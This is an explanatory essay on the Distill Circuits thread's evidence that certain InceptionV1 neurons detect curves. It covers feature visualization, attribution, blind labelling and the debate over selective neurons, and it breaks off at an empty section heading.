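# Converging Evidence in the Distill Circuits Work on InceptionV1

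## The network, the methods and the dispute over meaningful neurons

The Circuits thread is a series of short articles about the inner workings of InceptionV1, a neural network from 2014 that classifies images. Distill, an online machine learning journal, published the series in 2020 and 2021, and a group at OpenAI wrote most of it. The group proposed to go through the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one, working out what each responds to and how they connect. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that the typical neuron responds to something a person can understand, such as an edge, a curve or a floppy ear.

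The Circuits researchers' best-studied case is a family of neurons that, they argued, detect curved lines. They generated images that excite the neurons, found photographs that do the same, tested the neurons on artificial curves they drew, examined the weights and built a replacement by hand. They based their claim on the agreement of these results, not on any single test. Support from several methods that could each have contradicted a claim is called converging evidence. Whether it amounts to proof depends on what each method can miss, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the network computes.

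### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network under its other name, GoogLeNet. The 22-layer network competed in that year's ImageNet challenge, which supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection for training. Each program then had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. Seven versions of GoogLeNet combined had an error rate of 6.67%, the best result of 2014. A single version, using one crop of each image, had an error rate of 10.07%.

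Training starts with arbitrary weights. Each step measures the error in the network's answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and the process runs through the whole collection of training images many times. Any detectors in the finished network are a by-product of this process. Nobody specified them, so researchers have to investigate the network to find out what they are.

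### What a neuron computes

InceptionV1 takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer turns its input into a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. The layer that matters most for the curve detectors, mixed3b, has 480 channels of 28 by 28 numbers. All 784 numbers in a channel come from applying the same weights at different places in the picture, so a channel amounts to one detector. The Circuits articles therefore count a whole channel as one neuron and name it by layer and number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of mixed3b. The numbers are the neuron's activations, and a neuron "fires" where they are high.

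The network computes each activation by multiplying every number in a small patch of the previous layer by a weight and adding up the products. The layer mixed3b uses several patch sizes in parallel (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, plus a branch that pools neighbouring values) and stacks the results. In the 5 by 5 branch, a preliminary step reduces the incoming channels to 32, so each of the branch's 96 neurons has 25 × 32 = 800 weights of its own.

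Three inputs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an invented curve neuron receives 2.0 from a detector of short lines at a matching angle, with a weight of 0.5. It receives 1.0 from a detector at a slightly different angle, with a weight of 0.3, and 4.0 from a detector of lines running crosswise, with a weight of −0.4. It also has a constant offset, the bias, of −0.1. The sum is

(0.5 × 2.0) + (0.3 × 1.0) − (0.4 × 4.0) − 0.1 = −0.4.

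This is the neuron's pre-activation value. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output here is 0. If the crosswise input falls from 4.0 to 0.5, the sum and the output both become 1.0. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it, but the output doesn't show how strong the inhibition was, because pre-activations of −0.4 and −40 both become zero. Only the pre-activation value shows how close a silent neuron was to firing.

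The part of an image that can influence a neuron's activation at a given position is called its receptive field. It widens with depth because each layer combines neighbouring outputs from the layer before. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give imply that the receptive field in mixed3b is a square at most 91 pixels wide. Olah and colleagues put the radius of the preferred curves at around 60 pixels, so the field can cover an arc but not a whole circle of that size. The area that noticeably affects the activation is usually smaller than the theoretical receptive field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this area in another network by covering small patches of an image one at a time and recording how much a neuron's activation changed. In the network's fourth convolutional layer, the theoretical field was 131 pixels wide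 and the measured one about 60.

In the Circuits thread, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. A feature does not necessarily have its own neuron. A weighted combination of several neurons in a layer, called a direction, can also represent one.

### Making a feature visualization

The obvious way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by activation. The top photographs are the neuron's dataset examples. They are real images, but they are ambiguous, since a neuron that fires on photographs of boats may be responding to hulls or to water. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that the most informative image may not be in the set.

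Feature visualization builds an image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes the core of the method as calculating the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, which shows how to change that pixel's colour to make the neuron fire more. The calculation is the same kind used in training, except that it changes the image while the weights stay fixed. The process starts from random noise and increases the activation in many small steps.

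Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported in *Feature Visualization* that optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without further constraints, produces fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. They traced these patterns in part to layers that skip positions or pool them, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The remedy is regularization, meaning any added constraint that keeps the image looking reasonable. One option is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image as it forms, but this removes real edges along with the noise. Another is to shift, scale or rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive the movement can grow. A stronger option is to use a second model, trained on real photographs, to confine the search to realistic images. The pictures then look like photographs, but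 it becomes hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the second model.

The recipe in "Feature Visualization" does not use a learned model. It optimizes the image for 2,560 steps, and at each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It represents the image by its frequencies, with the colours decorrelated, instead of by raw pixels. This representation changes which direction is steepest and suppresses much of the noise by itself.

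A single optimized image can still show only one of the things that excite a neuron. So the authors optimized several at once and added a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image *a* they computed a table *G*ₐ, the Gram matrix, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of the two channels' activations summed over all positions. It records which channels tend to be active together, regardless of where. The diversity term is then

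*C* = −Σ cos(*G*ₐ, *G*_b), summed over all pairs of different images *a* and *b*,

where cos is the cosine similarity, near 1 for tables with the same pattern. The optimizer maximizes *C* together with the activation.

Optimizing a diverse set of images, rather than one, can clarify what a neuron detects. For neuron 143 of layer mixed4a, the single optimized image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, which pointed to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same technique showed that neuron 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A neuron with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic.

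Researchers were checking optimized images against real ones before 2017. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues used both methods to confirm a face neuron. They noted that the top test images can mislead because of noise, and that the optimizer can get stuck in a poor solution. Neither method shows how faithful the pictures are to the neuron's ordinary behaviour, which researchers tested directly from 2020 on.

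### Object neurons, texture and fragile patterns

In the mid-2010s, the textbook account of deep learning was that each layer combines features from the layer before, building from edges to parts to whole objects. Several teams reported neurons that fit this account. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to label scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores, without giving it the names of objects. They then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each neuron and asked them to name the common theme and mark the exceptions. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fit the theme, and in the deeper layers the themes were often objects.

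Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a score. They assembled images with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,197 concepts, marked the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%, and measured the overlap with each label, dividing the shared area by the combined area. A neuron counted as a detector if the ratio exceeded a lenient threshold of 0.04. Their better evidence came from a control that tested an earlier study's finding that single neurons were no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons, which preserves all its information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, which showed that the detectors belonged to the individual neurons rather than to the layer as a whole.

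Sceptics also raised other objections. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had human volunteers and four networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of the people's answers matched the shape, compared with 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the network the thread later studied. The networks' preference for texture came more from the training data than from the design. When a different network, ResNet-50, was trained on images with their textures replaced by those of paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

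This is strong evidence about how the network classifies images but weak evidence about what its neurons detect. A classifier may contain good curve detectors and still rely on fur to tell a cat from an elephant. Yet Olah and colleagues observed that many people had drawn the cruder conclusion that neural networks understand only texture.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, raised a harder problem for labelling neurons. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The researchers altered images in this way towards a target category, labelled them with that category, and trained new networks on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, but the networks still learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must have carried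 real information about the categories. If so, a neuron might track patterns that no human would name, and a simple label for it would be a mistake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes this reading, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit only flaws in one particular set of weights, not patterns of this kind.

### Do selective neurons matter?

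Even if some neurons really are selective, they might still be unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, holding one neuron at zero and measuring how much worse the network did. They scored a neuron's selectivity as the difference between its mean activation on its favourite category and its mean on all the others, divided by the sum of the two means. A neuron that averages 3 on its favourite and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5.

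In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity score barely predicted the damage from removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In networks for small colour photographs the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a large ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or generating the images that activate them most strongly, "may be misleading".

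They also acknowledged that their score measures selectivity for categories and that they had not measured selectivity for features. Curves appear in cars, snakes and teapots, so a perfect curve detector could score close to zero.

Within months, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported in reply that removing one neuron can hurt particular categories while barely changing overall accuracy, and that single neurons are more specialized in this way than random mixtures of neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then questioned ablation as a test. If ten neurons do the same job, removing one has no effect, which wrongly makes it look useless. They instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that networks do not need to learn it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023)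 later found that selectivity matters early in training. None of these experiments examined what a given neuron responds to.

### No agreed way to decide

The camps disagreed partly because they measured different things in different networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several of the measures to the same neurons, mainly in the 2012 network AlexNet, and got conflicting results. The crowd-worker method looks only at the images that excite a neuron most. If 50 of the top 60 show lamps, the neuron scores 0.83 as a lamp detector, even if it doesn't respond to most other lamps or responds moderately to thousands of images without lamps. When Gale and colleagues counted those misses and false alarms, the supposed object detectors did poorly, including ones that earlier work had identified in GoogLeNet. They concluded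 that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers.

That verdict depends on what "detector" means. Olah and colleagues complained that people lacked the language to separate "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". Their own definition of a meaningful feature is less strict than Gale's. The feature must genuinely respond to a property that can be put into words, but it may be noisy or imperfect, so a neuron could meet their definition without meeting Gale's.

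*Zoom In* describes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, using the ideas of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, a mature science has a paradigm, which is a shared sense of what to study, how to study it, and what counts as a good result. A field without one struggles to make progress. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked a paradigm, and they quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

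Deep learning researchers usually wanted a benchmark for ranking methods. The overlap score of Bau and colleagues can serve as one, but it illustrates a weakness of this approach, since a neuron scores well only if its concept is on a list of scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. An arc at one particular angle fits none of these categories well. Researchers in human–computer interaction preferred user studies, which test whether an explanation helps people. Olah and colleagues objected that both standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, when the question is whether the claims it produces are true.

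"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposes studying a trained network by the standards of natural science, as an object of investigation like an organism, with claims that are open to refutation. Claims about a whole network are too vague for that, so the paper proposes working on circuits, which are small sets of features together with the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, and a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. The paper acknowledges that each such claim covers very little of what the network does.

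At least some of the sceptics also wanted refutable claims. Leavitt and Morcos argued for them later the same year in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), where they also warned against the intuitive appeal of single neurons and said the search for category-selective ones might be a red herring. Olah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about single neurons. They offered the curve detectors as their test case, with seven arguments, several of which used classic methods of visual neuroscience.

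## March 2020: seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

The curve detectors served as evidence for a much larger proposal. Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
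3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if some of it might also turn out to be badly wrong.

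The claim about circuits depends on the claim about features, because a weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons respond to. Researchers could still study circuits if universality were false, but they would have to concentrate on a few important models and relearn most things for each one. If it were true, they could hope for a "periodic table of visual features". In March 2020 the group described its evidence for universality as anecdotal, and later articles in the thread added more.

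Olah and colleagues chose curves because they lie between features that almost everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubt, such as ears and faces. They defined curve detectors narrowly, excluding neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

### What each argument rules out

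A photograph that excites a curve neuron always contains other things besides a curve. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the thread's follow-up article, reports that many of the photographs that most strongly excite 3b:379 show clocks, so anyone who looked only at those photographs might conclude that the neuron detects clocks. Each of the seven arguments counts against some of these rival explanations but not others.

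| Argument | What Olah and colleagues did | Rival explanation it counts against | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Optimized images to make the neurons fire, and reliably got curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves, such as a clock's hands | A second trigger that excites the neuron less than curves do |
| 2. Dataset examples | Examined ImageNet images. Strong activations came from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from flawed or tilted curves | The optimized curve has no counterpart in real images | Anything that regularly accompanies curves in photographs |
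| 3. Synthetic examples | Drew curves with varied orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | The neuron needs a whole object, or fires for any line at the right angle | Triggers that nobody thought to draw |
| 4. Joint tuning | Rotated dataset examples. As one neuron gradually stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started | Each neuron detects a different thing that happens to include a curve | A mistake about the whole family |
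| 5. Feature implementation | Read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons | The response to curves is a side effect of some other computation | The combined effect of many small weights |
| 6. Feature use | Found that the later neurons drawing on them respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | The rest of the network ignores the information about curves | How far the network's final answers depend on it |
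| 7. Handwritten circuits | Set every weight of a substitute by hand, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals | The procedure read from the weights would not work | The original neurons work partly in some other way |

Feature visualization and dataset examples complement each other. In feature visualization, the optimizer adds something to an image only if it makes the neuron fire more, which Olah and colleagues called a causal link. If a neuron needed a clock to fire, its optimized image should include hands or numerals as well as an arc. Dataset examples provide no such link, but they show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, including whether a second kind of image also excites it. Olah and colleagues considered the two methods together "already quite a strong argument". In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah applied both methods to neuron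 4b:409, which fires on photographs of dogs. The photographs alone can't show whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimized image contained a snout, eyes and fur in a consistent arrangement, which suggests that it detects heads.

The two methods give the weakest evidence about activations between zero and the maximum. If a neuron responded strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated, the optimizer would never produce the unrelated thing. Olah and colleagues did look at photographs that cause moderate firing, and the June article examined the weaker activations much more closely.

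Drawn stimuli remove the clocks, since a drawn arc on a plain background has no dial, hands or numerals. But they only test what the experimenter thinks to draw. Someone who tested the polysemantic neuron 4e:55 only with drawings of cats would miss that it also responds to cars.

Rotating an image tests a family of neurons together, which gives evidence that no single neuron can provide. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, while an arc needs a full turn to match its starting position. If the neurons fire one after another as the image rotates through all 360 degrees, that pattern fits curves better than plain lines. But a boundary between a light area and a dark one also needs a full turn to match itself, so a family of ordinary edge detectors could produce the same pattern. The test with drawn straight lines and corners counts against that explanation.

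The circuit-based arguments (5, 6 and 7) have an advantage over all tests with images because no one can try every image, while each neuron has a limited number of weights and any second trigger has to act through them. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights arranged along the arc and no sign in the weights of another cause of firing. They acknowledged not understanding the role of many smaller weights, which can matter together if enough of them act in the same direction. Their analysis also combined two successive steps of the calculation into one, leaving out a ReLU.

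The circuit-based arguments are also not fully independent of the others. A positive weight from a neuron in the previous layer supports the claim of curve detection only if that earlier neuron detects short curves, and the evidence for that comes largely from its own optimized image and photographs. The same is true of the circle and spiral neurons in later layers. A systematic flaw in feature visualization could therefore mislead researchers about all these neurons at once.

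The handwritten circuit depends less on such labels, because it either responds to curves or does not. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later compared the artificial neurons with the real ones on drawn curves. If the artificial neurons respond to curves, the proposed procedure is sufficient to detect them, but this does not establish that InceptionV1 uses only that procedure, since two different sets of weights can give similar outputs on the images chosen for the comparison.

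### What the group concluded and conceded

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that make them fire are rare or have a weaker effect. They said the arguments do not exclude "some rare secondary case". Their evidence about rarity came from ImageNet, so a trigger that is rare there could be common in another dataset.

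Olah and colleagues also presented the seven arguments as a general toolkit and applied it to high-low frequency detectors, a feature that nobody had expected. These neurons respond when one side of their receptive field has a fine pattern and the other side a smooth one, which often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues believed that all seven methods worked here after some adaptation. For a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle, they suggested making the synthetic examples with a 3D model. Such tests take much more work for abstract features, so they expected to rely more on circuits for those features.

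Polysemantic neurons pose a more basic difficulty. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The group found a case where the network seemed to create this difficulty itself. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can still tell which one is present.

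The curve detectors were therefore a favourable case, in which one neuron appears to correspond to one feature. They are good evidence that understandable neurons exist. The broader claim that the typical neuron is understandable rested on thousands of hours of studying neurons, and the essay did not apply all seven tests to the other neurons. Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

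### The standards of neuroscience

Olah noted in the same slides that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects. Neuroscience had one, and Olah and colleagues cited David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex, a classic test of how single cells respond to controlled stimuli. They counted dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves among the field's classic methods, and concluded that their seven arguments seemed to meet its standards of evidence as they understood them. In the acknowledgements, they thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves and about the importance of families of neurons.

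The value of this comparison depends on how reliable the methods of neuroscience are, which is hard to judge in a brain because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. In a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, they removed each one in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing 1,565 of them had no effect, and removing 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple operations that are not specific to any game, so this result could mislead a researcher into thinking that some of them are specialized for Donkey Kong.

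Jonas and Kording applied methods including tuning curves and analysis of the complete wiring, and found interesting structure but no meaningful account of how the processor works. This weakens the appeal to neuroscience, since a claim can pass the field's usual tests and still describe a component wrongly. But the processor was a harder case than the curve detectors, because each game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, which drawn curves come much closer to doing.

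Olah and colleagues also discussed a stricter standard, under which understanding part of a system means being able to describe its inputs, operation and outputs well enough to replace it with a synthetic version. The handwritten circuit is an attempt to meet that standard. In March 2020, however, they claimed only that the substitute "significantly" mimicked the original.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

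Olah and colleagues called circuits "very much falsifiable" because of the weight-editing test that "Zoom In" proposes. If a circuit is small enough, the effect of an edit can be predicted mathematically. The invented curve neuron described earlier had a pre-activation of −0.4 because a detector of crosswise lines inhibited it. Setting the negative weight from that detector to zero raises the pre-activation to 1.2, so the neuron fires.

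That number can't be wrong, because the sum defines what the neuron does. The description in words can be tested, because it predicts that the edited neuron will now fire even when crosswise lines are present. If the neuron fired on photographs of grass instead, the description of its inputs would be wrong. Olah gave a real example from the network's system for recognizing animals. Removing a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals, as the group's account implied.

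In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, published seven months after "Zoom In", Leavitt and Morcos ranked hypotheses about selective neurons by strength. They considered the claim that such neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function unfalsifiable, because nobody can say what would be different if it were false. The claim that features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks is open to the same objection. The claim that selective neurons exist is testable, but Leavitt and Morcos considered it weak, because a neuron can exist without mattering to the network's function.

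The seven arguments address what the neurons detect much better than how much the network needs them. If the network needs curve neurons, removing them should reduce its accuracy on images of round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. Researchers should then remove a direction that represents curves across several neurons and compare the damage. None of the seven arguments includes this measurement. The argument from feature use comes closest, but it shows only that later neurons receive information about curves.

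Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judged that research on internal mechanisms tends to meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than heatmaps and visualizations do. They thought many current interpretations still fall short, because changing one supposed feature often alters several behaviours or has the expected effect on only some inputs.

### The microscope and the format of the thread

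The title "Zoom In" refers to moments when a new instrument changed what scientists could study. According to Olah and colleagues, microscopes had little impact on science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Interpretability researchers worried that others considered their work too qualitative to be scientific. Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and it changed the world. Their employer, OpenAI, named its online collection of neuron visualizations from several well-known vision models Microscope. Every neuron had its own link, so readers could quickly check a claim about it.

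Olah and Jermyn later developed this defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argued that some patterns are too complex and orderly to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, and so must reflect something real. Their examples included Hooke's cells and the weights between curve detectors. They added that people could still argue about how to interpret the weights, and that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

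This is a good argument that the weights contain structure, but it doesn't establish what the neurons detect. Schwann, similarly, was right that cells exist but wrong about how they form. Olah and Jermyn also warned that structure can come from the wrong source. Some heatmaps meant to explain a network's decision look organized mainly because they reproduce the outlines of the photograph.

The publication format was also an experiment, which the editors said might turn out to be great or terrible. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, to be published with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. It asked readers to treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel. The thread's previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

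This arrangement let the group publish a narrow result quickly, but it gave authors who already supported the project most of the say over what was added to it. The planned commentary could have balanced that, but the thread's index lists nine articles and no commentary. Leavitt and Morcos published their objections elsewhere.

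## June 2020: experiments on how the curve neurons respond

Three months after "Zoom In", the group published *Curve Detectors*, the detailed study it had promised. The article covers ten neurons in mixed3b and focuses on how they respond to images. The group left it to later articles to explain how the weights produce this behaviour and to compare curve neurons across models.

Cammarata and colleagues suspected that people disagree about neurons partly because they are making different claims. They thought one claim was easy to show, namely that when a curve neuron fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. They then listed four claims that they expected to be more contentious:

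- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that tends to accompany curves. Their evidence was feature visualization and attribution, a method that traces a neuron's activation on one image back to its inputs.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Their main evidence was drawn curves.
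- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function. Their evidence was photographs sorted by hand across the range of activations, together with attribution. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare.
- Family: the curve neurons together cover every orientation. The experiments with rotated photographs and drawn curves bear on this claim.

A neuron can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 responds to cats, so it would pass a test of causality for cats but fail a test of purity. A neuron that fired only on white arcs on a black background might be pure but would not be general.

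The article's case for using so many methods is that if every perspective "shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big". Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the thread in his Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the first three sources of evidence often convinced him, and then three more would follow. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, though they said they had grasped the basics at first glance. The months of work therefore mostly confirmed a quick reading. That is encouraging for the rest of the thread, because *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the group had given many other neurons only a few minutes each. But the group had picked curves partly because they are easy to study. Curves are simple to draw and appear only a few layers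 into the network, so a quick reading that holds for them may not hold for harder features.

### Optimized images and ordinary photographs

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a diversity term that rewards the optimizer for making different images. This is strong evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire. It is also evidence against the usual kind of polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds about equally to unrelated things, because the same technique had shown that 4e:55 responds to cats and cars.

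The optimized images contained two further details. The two sides of the curve have bright, opposite colours, so a change of colour at the boundary raises the activation. Short lines also stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect the authors called combing. They offered several explanations and favoured none of them:

- Many curved objects have such lines, including the spokes of a wheel and the marks around the rim of a clock.
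- The network may use the neurons to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may contrast more strongly with the curve than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

If the first explanation is right, training has made neurons labeled only as curve detectors somewhat sensitive to clocks and wheels. The effect is weak, but it slightly qualifies the causality claim.

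An optimized image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly. In "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1", the group compared these images to variable names in a computer program, which are easier to remember than numbers but do not describe everything the variable does. *Curve Detectors* considers two ways such an image could mislead. The neuron might behave differently at ordinary activations, or it might respond weakly to messy curves and also to something else. Testing either possibility requires ordinary photographs.

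The photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers focused on 3b:379 because some of the experiments needed a lot of manual work. They expected the core ideas to apply to all the curve neurons in mixed3b, but the detailed evidence about photographs comes from one of the ten.

The mean pre-activation of 3b:379 across the dataset was about −200, and the neuron fired in only 11% of cases. Its positive activations followed an exponential distribution. Each equal increase in activation divides the frequency by the same factor, so strong activations are very rare. The authors credited Brice Menard as the first they knew of to notice that many neurons follow this pattern.

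They then sampled images at random from every part of the range, including the negative values that the ReLU hides:

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimized image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or tilted |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
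| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

Photographs from across the neuron's activation range are better evidence of purity than the top photographs alone, because a second trigger with a moderate effect should appear somewhere in the middle. The most negative values come from curves in other orientations, which would be unexpected if the neuron detected round objects in general. The pattern fits a neuron that compares orientations and is inhibited by curves of the wrong orientation.

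### Attribution: which part of the image mattered

The researchers needed to know what in each photograph had excited the neuron. A neuron's activation on a photograph is a single number, so it does not show which part of the photograph caused it. For example, sorting clock photographs by how strongly they excite 3b:379 does not show whether the neuron is responding to the round rim or the numerals.

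A pre-activation is a sum, and attribution keeps the products in that sum separate. The invented curve neuron from the first section had inputs of 2.0, 1.0 and 4.0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, so its attributions are +1.0 from the matching line detector, +0.3 from its neighbour and −1.6 from the crosswise one. For 3b:379, the researchers computed these products for the neurons of the previous layer, mixed3a, at every position in 3b:379's receptive field. They called the resulting table the attribution tensor.

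A table of that size is hard to read, so they turned it into a picture. They took the absolute value of every entry, to keep the inputs that inhibited the neuron as well as those that excited it, and optimized an image to activate the mixed3a neurons in these proportions. For the invented neuron, the proportions would be 1.0, 0.3 and 1.6, so the picture would mainly show the crosswise line and the matching line.

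The pictures showed curves, which means that in the clock photographs the rim was driving the neuron. This is strong evidence that curves cause the neuron to respond, and it has the advantage over the optimized images of using real photographs. The pre-activation is a sum, so removing one input would change the total by that input's product, and each product therefore measures a real effect on the neuron. The calculation is an approximation because it leaves out one ReLU inside the layer.

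The pictures also depend on feature visualization a second time, because they use the mixed3a neurons' own optimized images to show what those neurons respond to. If one of those neurons also responded to something missing from its optimized image, the picture would show a fragment of a curve where the photograph contained something else.

### Sorting 800 images by hand

So far the researchers had looked at images while knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron, which makes it easy to see what one expects. To reduce this risk, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The team had divided the activations of 3b:379 into bins 100 units wide and drawn a fixed number of images at random from each bin. Cammarata put every image into one of four groups:

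- Curve: a curve with an orientation similar to the one in the neuron's optimized image, crossing most of the picture.
- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, having an angle that interrupts the arc, or being slightly off in orientation.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the one in the optimized image.

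When the researchers compared the labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly. Images labelled as curves dominated the high activations, and images labelled as opposing curves dominated the most negative ones. This separation is the study's strongest evidence that 3b:379 responds to what a person would call a curve, because the activations could not influence the labels.

Cammarata did not know the activations, but he knew the hypothesis, and three of his four categories referred directly to the neuron's optimized image. He was also the only labeller, so there is no way to measure how often a second person would have agreed.

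The harder problem was a set of images that activated the neuron but that Cammarata had not put in either matching group. When the team looked at the attribution pictures for these images, they found subtle curves in many of them. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages from looking at hundreds of curves, and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team suggested that in these cases 3b:379 is "a superhuman curve detector".

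That may be true, but the argument is partly circular. The labels were supposed to check the neuron, but the researchers used the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels. If every false alarm can be reclassified as a curve that the human missed, no image can count against the claim. The attribution pictures do at least show where in the photograph to look, so anyone can check. Another labeller who did not know which images had activated the neuron could have settled whether the faint curves were there.

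### How much the weak activations matter

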